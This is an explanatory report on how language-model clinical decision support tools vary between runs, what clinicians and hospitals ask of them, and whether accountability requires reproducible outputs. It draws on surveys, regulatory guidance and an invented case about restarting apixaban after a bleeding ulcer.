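# Reliability, traceability and accountability of language models in clinical decision support

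## How language models give clinical advice, and what reliability means

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a particular patient's care. Hospitals have used simple forms of it for decades, mostly as alerts inside the electronic patient record. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a newer form. A doctor can type in a description of a patient and get back a list of possible diagnoses, a suggested test or a treatment plan. But a doctor who asks the same question twice about the same patient can get two different plans, and much of the debate over whether medicine can rely on these tools starts with that inconsistency.

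The older kind of alert follows a rule that a person wrote. For example, the software might show a warning when a doctor orders a blood thinner for a patient whose platelet count is below some threshold. (Platelets are the blood cells that help clots form.) Such software is deterministic, meaning that an identical input always gives an identical output, so the same chart produces the same warning until somebody edits the rule. The rule may be a bad one, and doctors dismiss many of these warnings, but anyone who wonders why a warning appeared can look up the rule.

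### How a model builds an answer

A language model has no such rule to look up. It is a program whose internal numbers its developers have tuned on an enormous amount of text, so that it can score every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a passage. The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the model again on the longer text. A 300-word answer takes at least 300 draws. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* (Shyr, Ren and colleagues, 2025) explains that the output can therefore differ even when the model, its settings and the prompt (the user's input text) stay the same.

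How much chance enters each draw depends on a setting, the temperature, usually written T. The software divides each word's score by T, takes the exponential, and divides by the total for all the candidate words:

probability of a word = exp(score / T) ÷ sum of exp(score / T) over all candidates

Suppose the next word in a model's advice about a drug can only be "restart", with a score of 2, or "hold", with a score of 1. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39 and 2.72, so "restart" has a probability of about 0.73 and "hold" about 0.27. At temperature 0.5, the scores double to 4 and 2, the exponentials become 54.6 and 7.39, and the probabilities become about 0.88 and 0.12. The lower temperature widens the gap between the two words but doesn't change their order. The chance of drawing the same word in all five of five runs is about 21% at temperature 1 and 53% at temperature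 0.5.

As the temperature nears zero, the most likely word takes almost all of the probability. Setting it to zero removes chance from the choice of words, but answers can still vary for other reasons. Many systems also exclude the least likely words before drawing. Shyr and colleagues ran their tests at a temperature of 0.5 and allowed only the 30 most likely tokens at each step, to keep out incoherent answers while leaving room for real variation.

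A single word sampled early can greatly change the rest of an answer, because the model scores each possible next word based on all the text so far. An answer that opens with "hold" tends to continue with reasons for holding, so two runs that differ at one word may end up as fluent notes with opposite advice. Much other variation is harmless. Shyr and colleagues give the example of "The diagnosis is meningitis" and "Diagnosis is meningitis", which no clinician would treat differently.

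### One patient, five answers

People who call a clinical tool reliable may mean any of five properties: accuracy, repeatability, reproducibility, traceability or faithfulness. An invented case helps distinguish them.

Suppose a 74-year-old woman takes apixaban, a blood thinner, because she has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can let clots form in the heart and travel to the brain. She comes into hospital with a bleeding stomach ulcer. The team stops the apixaban and a specialist seals the ulcer. Two days later she is stable, and a junior doctor has to work out when she should restart the drug. The ulcer may bleed again if she restarts too early, and she may have a stroke if she waits too long. The doctor gives a language model a summary of the chart and asks when to restart, repeating this in five separate sessions. Four of the answers are to restart seven days after the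 bleed, and one is to hold the drug for four weeks. A panel of specialists who had read the whole chart would choose seven days.

Accuracy is how often the output is right, which here is four times out of five, or 80%. Measuring it requires a reference outside the model. In medicine that reference is often a panel's opinion, as it is here.

Repeatability is how closely the outputs agree when someone reruns the same input under the same conditions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, defines it in draft guidance as "the closeness of agreement of repeated measurements taken under the same conditions". One simple measure is the share of pairs of answers that match. The five answers here make ten pairs, six of which match, so repeatability by this measure is 60%. If all five answers had been the incorrect "four weeks", repeatability would have been perfect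 and accuracy zero.

A language model's consistent answers may be no more likely to be correct than its inconsistent ones. Shyr and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4, now an old model, on 518 questions from the US medical licensing examination, running each question 100 times under each of five prompts. Using physicians' markings from an earlier study, they compared repeatability scores between the cases the model had diagnosed correctly and those it had got wrong. For four of the prompts, they found no significant difference. For the fifth, which asked for intuitive reasoning, one of their two repeatability measures was higher for correct diagnoses. The study covered only one model and one set of exam questions, so its results may not apply to every tool, but they are enough to make consistency a weak reason for trusting an answer.

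Average scores can also hide changes in individual patients' classifications from one run to the next. In *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, a study of patients due for knee replacement, a model sorted clinical cues in three separate runs. The overall scores were similar, but any two runs agreed on only 95.1 to 96.6% of the 408 individual classifications, so 14 to 20 classifications differed between them.

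Measuring reliability also requires deciding when two answers agree. Requiring identical wording is far too strict. Shyr and colleagues use software that turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They measure how closely each pair of lists points in the same direction (the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1), average over all the pairs and rescale the result to lie between 0 and 1. This is quick enough for hundreds of thousands of answers. However, two notes about the woman with the ulcer could share nearly every sentence, differ only in "seven days" and "four weeks", and still score as very similar. *Assessing the reliability of AI-generated responses to patient-oriented lung cancer questions* used a slower method. The researchers put 79 questions to each chatbot five times, and two experts read each set of five answers together and judged whether a patient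 would come away with the same understanding. This seems the better test for advice that someone will act on.

Reproducibility is how closely outputs agree when specified conditions change, such as the wording of the prompt or the person asking, though the lung cancer study uses the word for reruns with nothing changed. Shyr and colleagues changed the instructions, asking the model in one version to reason from probabilities and in another from the underlying physiology. On the ward the change might be smaller. A junior doctor might ask, "When should she restart apixaban?" while a senior colleague looking at the same chart asks, "Is it safe to leave her off apixaban for now?" and gets the answer "four weeks" on all five runs. The two doctors may still end up with different plans for the same patient, even though the senior doctor's answers are perfectly repeatable.

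Traceability is the ability to follow an output back to the inputs, sources, model version and settings that produced it. If the team acts on the four-week answer and the woman has a stroke in the third week, her family and the hospital will want to know what happened. They will need to find out whether the chart summary mentioned that the specialist had sealed the ulcer, which articles, if any, the software retrieved, which version of the model was running, and at what temperature. If the product stored all of this, the answer is traceable, even if the model never produces the same answer again. If the doctor used a public chatbot and closed the window, the hospital may have only the doctor's memory to rely on.

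A model's explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that determined the answer. Suppose the explanation for the four-week answer was the patient's poor kidney function. The doctor changes the kidney result to normal and asks again, and the advice is still four weeks. The doctor then restores the kidney result and deletes an old nursing note's mention of a fall, and the advice becomes seven days. This suggests that the recommendation depended on the fall and not on kidney function. Because answers also vary by chance, the doctor would need to rerun each version many times to be sure that the deletion made the difference. A stored record alone would not reveal the problem, because it would show only that the input included both the kidney result and the fall, and that the answer was four weeks.

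Doctors vary too, and two good specialists might disagree about this woman. Shyr and colleagues acknowledge this but say the key difference is that clinicians can explain their reasoning and put the disagreement in context. That is a fair point, but it assumes that a doctor's explanation accurately reflects how they reached the decision. People disagree about whether someone who must answer for a decision also needs to be able to reproduce it.

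### Who is involved

Several parties shape the advice before it reaches the clinician. A foundation model company trains the general-purpose model. A product maker builds a clinical tool on top of it, writes the standing instructions, connects the tool to medical journals or the patient record, and often chooses settings such as the temperature. A hospital buys the product, sets it up and decides who may use it. The clinician asks the question and acts on the answer, and the patient bears the consequences.

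One company can fill two of these roles, as OpenAI does when it offers ChatGPT directly to doctors. The chain can also include more companies than a hospital might expect. Epic, which makes the patient record software for 42% of the hospital market, says it uses "a variety of different models through the Microsoft Azure platform", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*. So Microsoft sits between Epic and at least some of the firms that train the models. A change made by a company further up the chain could alter the advice about apixaban even if nobody on the ward changed anything.

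When a company builds a product on another developer's model, both the company and the FDA may be unsure how that model works, MedTech Dive reported in 2026. In the same article, Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, says vendors should release products that continue to perform well, and hospitals should vet them and use them responsibly. She says that in her experience "that's not always happening" on the vendors' side.

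### The tools in use in late 2026

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) gives the broadest picture of AI use by physicians in the United States, with responses from 1,692 physicians in January and February. Of those who answered the question on use, 72% used at least one kind of AI in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81% also counts physicians who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Physicians also used AI to summarize charts (28%) and to assist with diagnosis (17%), though some of the 17% may be using image-reading software rather than language models.

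General chatbots are probably the most familiar route. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians’ AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes* reports a March 2026 survey of 1,165 physicians in seven countries, in which 92% used generative AI (software that produces text or images) in clinical practice and 83% used ChatGPT. The 92% may differ from the American 72% because of the countries, the samples or the wording of the questions, so both figures are best read as rough estimates.

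Literature-search assistants answer a clinical question from published research. The best usage figures for these tools are for OpenEvidence. A study in the medical journal *JAMA* followed about 950,000 American physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who used it between January 2024 and June 2026. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, the number of monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 over that time, and clinicians submitted about 270 million queries. Just over half (51.9%) concerned clinical decisions, mainly treatment and management; diagnosis made up 13.9%. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), a blog essay about the study, adds that three of the researchers came from OpenEvidence, and that between 35% and 88% of questions, depending on the specialty, fell outside the clinician's own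 field. Answers to those questions are harder to check, because clinicians are least able to spot a bad answer in someone else's specialty. The study did not assess whether the answers were right.

Other tools sit inside the patient record and can read the chart without anyone pasting it in. Epic told Fierce Healthcare that clinicians were using its chart summaries more than 16 million times a month by February 2026, nearly three times the November figure. Epic also says that 85% of its customers are live with its generative AI, but that total includes billing tools and a scheduling assistant for patients, so it is weak evidence of how widely the AI is used for clinical advice. TechTarget's *Survey*, an independent source, reports a lower figure for 2024, when 31.5% of 2,174 US hospitals were early adopters of generative AI in the record. In August 2026 Epic launched Ergo Visit, which finds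 patterns across a patient's record and guides the clinician through an outpatient appointment, according to Hughes (2026) in *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool*. Search assistants are also becoming more like these tools. *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System* (Pennic, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence now offers to connect with any patient record system, with no licence or integration fee.

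MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has authorized more than 1,500 devices with some AI component, but as of September 2026 none that uses generative AI. A lawyer told the publication that most generative tools on the market are limited to areas where the device rules do not apply.

The newest kind is the clinical agent, a language model that takes steps itself, such as searching a record or placing an order. Oracle sells one that listens to the appointment and drafts orders for laboratory tests, scans and prescriptions, which a physician then reviews and approves (Oracle, 2026). The agent draws on the patient's earlier orders and the physician's ordering habits. Epic's note-writing tool queues up orders in a similar way, and *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026) reports that Epic's agents have been able to carry out tasks in other companies' applications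 since October 2026. Good public counts of how many orders begin this way are hard to find. For the woman with the ulcer, an agent could turn a spoken remark about restarting her blood thinner into a draft prescription for apixaban, with the drug and date filled in, for a doctor to approve.

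## What clinicians and hospitals ask of these tools

Most American physicians want somebody they trust to have tested an AI tool before they adopt it. In its 2026 survey, the American Medical Association (AMA) asked physicians to rate, from 1 to 5, how important each of 21 attributes was "in facilitating the adoption of tools using AI into your practice". Of the 1,490 who answered, 88% gave a 4 or 5 to having a trusted entity validate the tool's safety and efficacy and monitor it over time, and 86% did so for assurances about data privacy. The ranking is more informative than the percentages, because respondents didn't have to choose between attributes and a majority rated all but two of them as important. Physicians gave more importance to whether a tool had passed a test than to whether colleagues used or recommended it.

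The AMA's question covered all kinds of AI, including software for notes and billing, and most surveys in this area are just as broad. Physicians may well want more from a tool that advises them on treatment.

### Accuracy, sources and fit with the work

Accuracy is the most common worry. Doximity, which runs a professional network for doctors and offers its own AI search tool, surveyed 3,151 US physicians for *State of AI in Medicine 2026* (2026). When asked to select their greatest barriers or concerns about using AI, 71% chose "accuracy and reliability", which ranked first in all 15 specialties. Legal and regulatory uncertainty came next at 48%, Anuja Vaidya reported for TechTarget. In epocrates' April 2026 survey of 519 clinicians, three in four named accuracy as a persistent problem. Lack of trust was a problem for 82% of respondents and 89% of those already using AI, so experience with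 the tools doesn't seem to have reassured people.

Clinicians also want to see where an answer came from. In 2025, Elsevier, which publishes medical journals, asked what would increase trust in clinical AI tools. According to HIT Consultant (2025), 68% of respondents chose automatic citation of references, 65% chose confidentiality of the data they enter, and 65% chose training on high-quality peer-reviewed content. As a journal publisher, Elsevier has an interest in the answers about citation and training content, but other surveys have had similar results.

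One of them, a small German study, asked specifically about language models that recommend treatment. Stalp, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Physicians’ acceptance of large language model–based clinical decision support tools*, surveyed 29 of the 38 doctors in a university department that treats gynaecological cancers. The doctors rated statements from 1 (no agreement) to 7 (full agreement). The median was 7 for each of these demands:

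- The tool should state its uncertainty openly.
- It should draw on current guidelines and take account of the individual patient.
- It should show references and the strength of the evidence.
- Somebody should validate it for each specific use before the hospital introduces it.
- A human should co-sign its recommendations.

The doctors' median score for adopting a recommendation without checking it was 1. They also wanted the system to log prompts and outputs. Stalp and colleagues suspect that some respondents tended to agree with whatever they read. Because nearly every demand scored 7, the scores don't show which one the doctors would give up first.

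Clinicians under time pressure value a tool's fit with their workflow almost as much as its transparency. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 emergency and intensive care clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and interviewed 11. All 57 rated transparency as important or very important, and 91% gave a high rating to avoiding disruption to their work. One nurse said that if a tool "make[s] me click more, people will avoid it". When shown mock alerts, 10 of the 11 interviewees preferred one they could choose to open, and 7 preferred a fuller explanation with a link to the study behind it. The mock-ups came from an older kind of machine-learning alert, so these preferences may not carry over to a chatbot.

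The Emory clinicians' trust also depended on how sick the patient was. Three quarters said they would trust AI recommendations for a stable patient on a ward, but only 44% would for a critically ill patient in intensive care.

### Liability and a say in adoption

The AMA asked 1,419 physicians to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it. Clear liability frameworks came first, with an average rank of 3.0 and 31% of first choices. Surveillance of products already on the market, including reports of harm, came second at 3.4, and rules on telling patients about AI use came last at 4.8. Coverage under standard malpractice insurance was also among the top attributes in the AMA's longer list.

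One clinician told epocrates, "Everything still falls on the clinician, but the AI has no accountability." Others are less worried. Stalp and colleagues found a median score of 5 for uncertainty about legal accountability in a single department, but the middle half of the answers covered almost the whole scale, so respondents disagreed about whether there was a problem at all.

Physicians also want to help choose the tools. In the AMA survey, 55% wanted their organization to consult them about adoption and another 30% wanted responsibility for it. Many don't know how their employer decides. Only 8% of Doximity's respondents said their institution's process was clear and that they understood the policies, while 47% called it "still evolving".

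### Where consistency ranks

Clinicians rarely bring up consistency on their own. Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care*, invited 1,005 British general practitioners (GPs) to comment on the topic, and 611 did. The researchers sorted the comments into eight subthemes, including the need for training, scepticism about accountability and doubts about AI's clinical judgment. No subtheme was about a model changing its answer. This is weak evidence that GPs are indifferent to consistency, because the comments averaged 13 words and 72% of those who wrote them had never used generative AI in practice, so most had had no chance to notice the problem at work.

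People who use these tools report problems that may include inconsistent answers. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 German trainees in general practice, all of whom used AI. Twelve described false or contradictory information, but the researchers counted contradictions together with invented references, so it is unknown how many had seen a model contradict itself. AI users in the epocrates survey named "inconsistent performance" along with invented facts and documentation errors, but epocrates gives no percentage for it.

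Surveys that give clinicians a list to choose from seldom include consistency. Doximity's combines "accuracy and reliability" in a single item, so it can't distinguish doctors who worry only about wrong answers from those who worry only about changing ones. At Emory, 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights, and 54% agreed that it reduces "decision variability", which refers to differences in care, not to differences in a model's answers when it is rerun. Wolters Kluwer's *How are shadow AI tools used in healthcare?* ranks eight risks of AI as healthcare staff see them. Inaccurate outputs come fourth, behind patient safety, privacy and data breaches, and consistency does not appear. It is also absent from the attributes that the AMA reported. Consistency therefore has no measured rank among clinicians' demands.

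Researchers who test the models are much more likely than clinicians to mention that answers vary between runs. The review *Current applications and challenges in large language models for patient care* counts 38 studies that list non-reproducible output as a limitation. The most likely reason for the difference is that researchers run a question many times and a clinician runs it once. A junior doctor who asked once about the woman with the bleeding ulcer would have had a one in five chance of getting "four weeks", with no sign that most runs gave seven days. Clinicians and hospitals that ask for validation may also be implicitly asking for consistency, since a good test result is useful on the ward only if the tool behaves there roughly as it did in the test.

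### What hospitals should check before adoption

A senior cardiologist in Jordan, interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, wanted AI to be proven "in our patients and in our hospital". The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit founded by clinicians, gave American hospitals similar advice in September 2025 in their *Guidance on Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. The Joint Commission (2025) had announced the partnership that June, aiming to reach more than 80% of US healthcare organizations. The guidance is not binding (Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*), but advice from an accrediting body may carry more weight than most.

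The Joint Commission's AI guidance has seven elements, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations*: governance structures, patient privacy, data security, ongoing quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and education and training. Repeatability is relevant to several of these elements, though it is not one itself.

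The Joint Commission and CHAI want hospitals to validate tools locally before deployment and then monitor performance continuously, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Joint Commission, CHAI Provide Framework for AI Use in Clinical Settings*. A hospital can run each test case once for a conventional alert, but it would need to rerun at least some cases for a language model. Otherwise, it could approve the tool without learning that its answers to the same case change.

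Monitoring matters because earlier validation results may no longer apply once a foundation model company updates the model underneath a product. The guidance lets hospitals fit the checks to the staff and money they have. The trade magazine 24x7 reports that the two bodies also plan governance playbooks and a voluntary certification programme.

Incident reporting captures a case only if someone suspects that the tool contributed to it. If the woman with the ulcer had a stroke in her third week without apixaban, her doctors might attribute it to a difficult judgment about bleeding and never mention the chatbot.

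Physicians still need much more training in AI. In the AMA survey, 27% of physicians had received no AI training, and only 11% of those with some training had received "a lot"; 92% wanted more. *Oncologists' knowledge, attitudes and needs about artificial intelligence in clinical oncology*, a survey of 25 cancer doctors in Luxembourg, found that all of them had used language models, including five who had used them for clinical decision support, and that 22 had no formal training in AI.

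According to Blease and colleagues, the General Medical Council, which registers doctors in Britain, advises individual doctors to apply professional judgment when they use AI. The researchers consider this too little to settle GPs' concerns about accountability, privacy and when they may use the tools. Their criticism seems right, because a GP can judge whether one answer looks sensible but can't tell from judgment alone how often the tool would have given a different one.

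Staff may not know what their organization's AI rules contain. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* reports that, among people aware of their organization's AI policies, 51% knew of lists of approved and unapproved tools, 35% knew of guidelines for validating the accuracy and reliability of outputs, and 22% said their organization had a policy dividing responsibility between clinicians and AI. In the German cancer department, 24% of doctors knew their university's guidelines.

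### What staff do in practice

Clinicians say they want validated tools, but many use tools that nobody at their hospital has checked. In December 2025, Wolters Kluwer, which sells a clinical reference product with its own AI assistant, surveyed 518 US healthcare providers and administrators about "shadow AI", meaning AI tools their organization had not authorized. Paone (2026), in *Survey finds use of unauthorized ‘shadow AI’ tools running rampant*, reports that 40% had encountered such a tool at work and nearly 20% had used one. BenefitsPRO's *Unsanctioned AI tool usage surges in health care amid staff burnout* (2026) reports the same results differently, saying that 40% had encountered a tool without using it and another 17% had used one, which would bring the total who had encountered one to 57%. According to EMARKETER, about one in ten respondents had used an unauthorized tool for direct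 patient care.

These figures may be too low because they rely on people admitting to something their employer has not allowed. Some people may not know whether they have permission. *General practitioners' opinions of generative artificial intelligence in the UK*, which covers the same 1,005 GPs, notes that it remains unclear which uses are authorized because there is no comprehensive policy, and that some respondents may not have disclosed their use.

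Becker's Hospital Review's *Shadow AI goes ‘mainstream’ in healthcare* reports a smaller survey by Black Book Market Research, which found that 58% of 136 front-line staff had used general tools such as ChatGPT for work in the past month. Much of that use was for letters and emails, though some staff used the tools to synthesize clinical information. Hospitals can approve general chatbots, so such use is not always unauthorized. Elsevier's *Clinician of the Future 2026* finds that 56% of clinicians who use AI turn to general tools frequently or always, while 34% use tools built for clinical work that often, up from 22% in 2025.

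Wolters Kluwer's Yaw Fellin says in the company's January 2026 announcement that doctors and administrators choose AI for speed and workflow, and may take risks when they have no approved option. In the AMA survey, 71% of physicians were concerned about patient privacy with tools from outside their institution, compared with 42% for tools it provides.

Clinicians also do not always act as though they want the references they ask for. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, expert physicians assessed model answers to complex medical dilemmas, and their satisfaction did not correlate with objective measures of citation quality. Only six of the 17 German trainees described checking the sources a model gave them. Twelve compared its answer with a guideline or reference work they already trusted, which is probably the better check.

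The trainees mostly used freely available AI apps on personal devices, and seven of their practices had no AI built into their systems. Nine trainees used a model to confirm an assessment they had already made. One explained that a GP trainee has no senior doctor at hand, whereas in the hospital "you just call the senior physician."

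## The view that the same patient must get the same answer

Unlike a senior physician advising a trainee, a language model can't be called on to defend its advice later, so a person or an organization has to answer for what it recommends. On one view, they can do that properly only if the model would give the same recommendation again for the same patient. Shyr and colleagues come close to this view when they warn that variable answers may undermine clinicians' trust and disrupt their decisions, even if the model is accurate on average.

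### What it means to answer for a decision

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor (a person or an organization) and a forum that judges the actor, such as a court or a professional association. The actor has to tell the forum what they did and justify it, and the forum can ask questions before passing judgement. The actor may then face consequences, from a fine to a ruined reputation. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is only providing information.

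If the woman with the bleeding ulcer has a stroke while she is off apixaban, her doctor, the hospital or the company that made the tool could be held accountable. The model couldn't be, because it has no money to lose and no licence to practise.

This definition doesn't include repetition. One of Bovens's examples is Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner who appeared before a Belgian criminal court and the European Court of Justice after allegations of nepotism and corruption. The judges could assess what she had done without having her repeat it. Anyone who thinks accountability depends on reproducible outputs therefore has to explain why software is different.

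The philosopher Andreas Matthias offered one explanation in 2004, when he introduced the term "responsibility gap". People normally hold a manufacturer or an operator responsible for a machine because that person could roughly predict and control what it would do. Matthias argued that nobody has enough control over a machine that keeps learning while in use. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can know what it will have learned by next year, so it seems unfair to blame either of them, but then an injured person has nobody to hold responsible.

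His argument needs some adjustment here, because a typical language model doesn't learn from each conversation. Its internal numbers stay fixed until the company updates it. But nobody can predict the random draw, so neither the company that set the temperature nor this woman's doctor knew that the answer would be "four weeks". If the tool always gave the same answer, the company could at least have found out in advance what the tool would recommend for such a patient.

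This gap is weaker than the one Matthias described. The company chose the temperature, and it could have run the question 100 times to learn how often the bad answer appeared. A bottling company knows that a few of its bottles will burst but not which ones, and few people would excuse it on that ground. The case for reproducible outputs has to rest on four more specific arguments.

### Finding the cause of an error

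*Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes Johan Olsen, who wrote in 2015 that "accountability involves establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility." An investigator asking why the woman went four weeks without her blood thinner would have at least two explanations to check. The tool may have given bad advice based on a good summary of her chart. Or the doctor may have forgotten to mention that a specialist had sealed the ulcer, in which case "four weeks" was a reasonable reply.

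With ordinary software, the investigator would enter the complete summary again and fault the tool if it returned "four weeks". Any other answer would mean the doctor had probably typed something else. But this tool returns "four weeks" only one time in five, so a single rerun will most likely produce "seven days", and the investigator may blame the doctor for the tool's mistake.

Fourteen reruns give a 96% chance of seeing the bad answer at least once, but an error that occurs once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 reruns to find with similar confidence. Working out what triggered the error is harder. Suppose the investigator suspects the old nursing note about a fall, and deleting it would cut the rate of "four weeks" from 20% to 10%. Detecting that change by the usual statistical standards takes about 200 runs with the note and 200 without it. The investigator also needs access to the same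 version of the model, which the company may have replaced.

So the argument identifies a real difficulty, though a persistent investigator can overcome it for common errors. Device regulators have mostly looked for other solutions. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) recommends traceability, version control and detailed logs so that manufacturers can tell whether a failure came from the AI model or from the rest of the software, and trace its root cause. People who think a full record is enough can fairly cite this as support.

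### What a test result covers

Hospitals test a tool to learn how it will behave with future patients, so the test is useful only if the behaviour recurs. Suppose two tools each score 80% on the same 100 cases, with one run per case. Tool A gets the same 80 right and the same 20 wrong every time. Tool B gets each case right on four runs out of five. The hospital can study tool A's 20 failures, perhaps find that they all involve kidney disease, and tell doctors not to use it for those patients. Tool B's failures would be different next week and could occur in any group of patients.

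However, a test can measure behaviour that varies. A drug trial may show that a treatment works for 60% of patients without showing which ones. Similarly, a hospital that reruns each case can learn that tool B is right four times in five, and that rate may hold on the ward even though individual answers change. The argument therefore requires only stable rates, a much weaker requirement than identical answers.

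The regulators in IMDRF accept that a model's outputs may differ from those in the tests before sale without the model having become better or worse. They suggest that manufacturers develop measures that allow for variation, and monitoring that can tell ordinary variation from a real decline.

### Treating like patients alike

An old principle of justice, usually traced to Aristotle, is that like cases deserve like treatment. Anyone who treats two people differently should be able to point to a relevant difference between them. A second woman in the next bed could have the same age, ulcer, heart rhythm and kidney function. If the doctor asks the model about both women and follows its advice, one could restart apixaban after seven days and the other after four weeks. If the second woman then had a stroke and asked why her neighbour restarted first, the only true answer would be that the software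 randomly selected a different word in her case.

Doctors sometimes let chance decide who gets which treatment. In a randomized trial, a computer assigns the treatment, but the researchers don't yet know which treatment is better and the patients have agreed to take part. A hospital might hold a lottery for a scarce drug because it can't treat everyone. Neither justification applies to the two women.

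This seems the hardest argument to rebut, because even with a complete log and many reruns, the second woman would have no reason for why her answer was different. A doctor who checked both answers against a guideline would probably catch the difference, but then the women would be treated equally because of the doctor and the guideline, not the model.

Fairness requires reproducibility as well as repeatability, because two patients' charts never match word for word. A tool could give the same answer every time it reads a given chart and still treat the two patients differently because one summary says "GI bleed" and the other says "bleeding ulcer".

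### Challenging the advice

A forum that questions an actor needs something definite to question. Suppose the family's expert tells a court that four weeks was too long. The hospital reruns the question, gets "seven days" and says that the tool's advice matches the expert's opinion. The family may then struggle to show that the tool ever gave bad advice.

Courts routinely deal with unrepeatable events, though. They use witnesses or notes to establish what spoken instruction a surgeon gave, and a stored copy of the model's answer would likewise establish what the model told the clinician.

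Consistent answers matter more while the patient can still influence the decision. If she objects to waiting four weeks, and the doctor asks the tool again and gets "seven days", neither of them can tell whether the tool corrected a mistake or the answer changed by chance. A doctor who prefers one answer can also keep asking until it appears, and save only that one. A tool that always gave the same answer to the same question would prevent this, but the doctor might still get a different answer by rewording the question.

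### Software as a measuring instrument

Regulators already want some medical software to give consistent results. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on what companies should submit when they seek permission to market a device that uses AI. Under the draft, validation should show that the device can consistently meet its specifications and performs "predictably and reliably" in the patients it is intended for.

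An appendix describes precision studies, which take repeated measurements of the same patient. These studies measure repeatability if the operator and the device stay the same, and reproducibility if they change. The FDA defines reproducibility as "the closeness of agreement of repeated measurements taken under different, pre-specified conditions". Because the company has to choose the conditions beforehand, it can't pick the ones that gave the best results afterwards.

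The FDA suggests summarizing the results with the standard deviation, which measures how far readings typically fall from their average, and the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of that average. If a model puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 58%, 60% and 62% in three runs, the average is 60%, the standard deviation is 2 percentage points and the coefficient of variation is 3.3%. These statistics suit a number much better than a treatment plan. The five answers about apixaban were 7, 7, 7, 7 and 28 days. Their coefficient of variation is 84%, which correctly indicates a problem, but their average is 11.2 days, which the model never recommended.

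The FDA's draft recommends evaluating a device's precision, meaning its repeatability and reproducibility, only "when feasible, and appropriate". Its examples of exceptions are X-rays, which could harm the patient if repeated, and monitors tracking something that may change before a second reading. Neither problem arises with a language model that reads a stored chart, since a company can run the model on the same chart 100 times without involving the patient.

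The document probably remains a draft, and its recommendations are nonbinding. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the B-list, for guidance the agency will publish if resources allow. At the start of the next fiscal year, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for 2027, which may include this document. The document also applies only to products that count as medical devices, which excludes many of the generative tools doctors now use.

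The FDA is considering a different approach for devices that use generative AI. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the agency has asked for comments on a "competency-based" framework, which is more like examining a doctor than calibrating a monitor.

Expectations are stricter in drug safety. Drug companies must collect and assess reports of side effects, and the industry's good-practice rules (GxP) require them to validate the software they use for this by documenting that it consistently does what the company intends. *A review for navigating the trade-offs* (Sugihara, Milosavljevic and colleagues, 2026) describes consistent results as a prerequisite for this validation, and poor reproducibility as a major obstacle to using language models in drug-safety work.

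Drug-safety teams need consistent coding because they look for patterns across many reports. If a model codes the same report as "liver failure" on Monday and "abnormal liver test" on Tuesday, the recorded number of liver failures changes even though no patient's condition has changed. But Sugihara and colleagues write about extracting facts from text, where there is usually one correct entry. When to restart apixaban is a matter of judgement, so the drug-safety standard doesn't automatically apply to clinical advice.

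### The same words, the same meaning or the same decision

People who want "the same answer" could mean identical text, the same meaning or the same clinical decision. "Restart apixaban on day 7, as the ulcer is sealed" and "With the ulcer closed, she can resume apixaban a week after the bleed" express the same meaning in different words. "Restart on day 7, because her stroke risk is high" leads to the same decision for a different reason.

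None of the four arguments requires identical text. An investigator trying to recreate an error needs to see the wrong decision again, however the model phrases it. A hospital testing the tool needs to know how often it recommends each decision. The second woman on the ward cares about when she gets her drug, and she needs the decision to stay the same even if the chart is worded differently.

A patient who challenges the advice also needs the reasons to stay the same between runs, because they are what she disputes. Suppose the tool recommends waiting four weeks because of her kidneys, and she shows that her kidneys are fine. If the next run recommends the same wait based on a fall instead, she has to start her challenge again.

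Identical text does have one practical advantage, which is that a computer can check it without an expert's judgement or a similarity score.

An answer can also repeat by luck. A tool that gives "four weeks" one time in five and "seven days" otherwise has about a one in three chance of giving "seven days" five times in a row. Shyr and colleagues therefore add a measure based on the entropy of the probabilities behind each word. Entropy is zero when one word has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads across more words. In the earlier example of "restart" or "hold", the entropy is 0.84 bits at a temperature of 1 and 0.53 bits at 0.5. Shyr and colleagues describe two runs that both give meningitis as the diagnosis. A doctor could not tell the runs apart from their answers, but in one the model assigns meningitis a high probability, while in the other several diagnoses are about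 equally likely.

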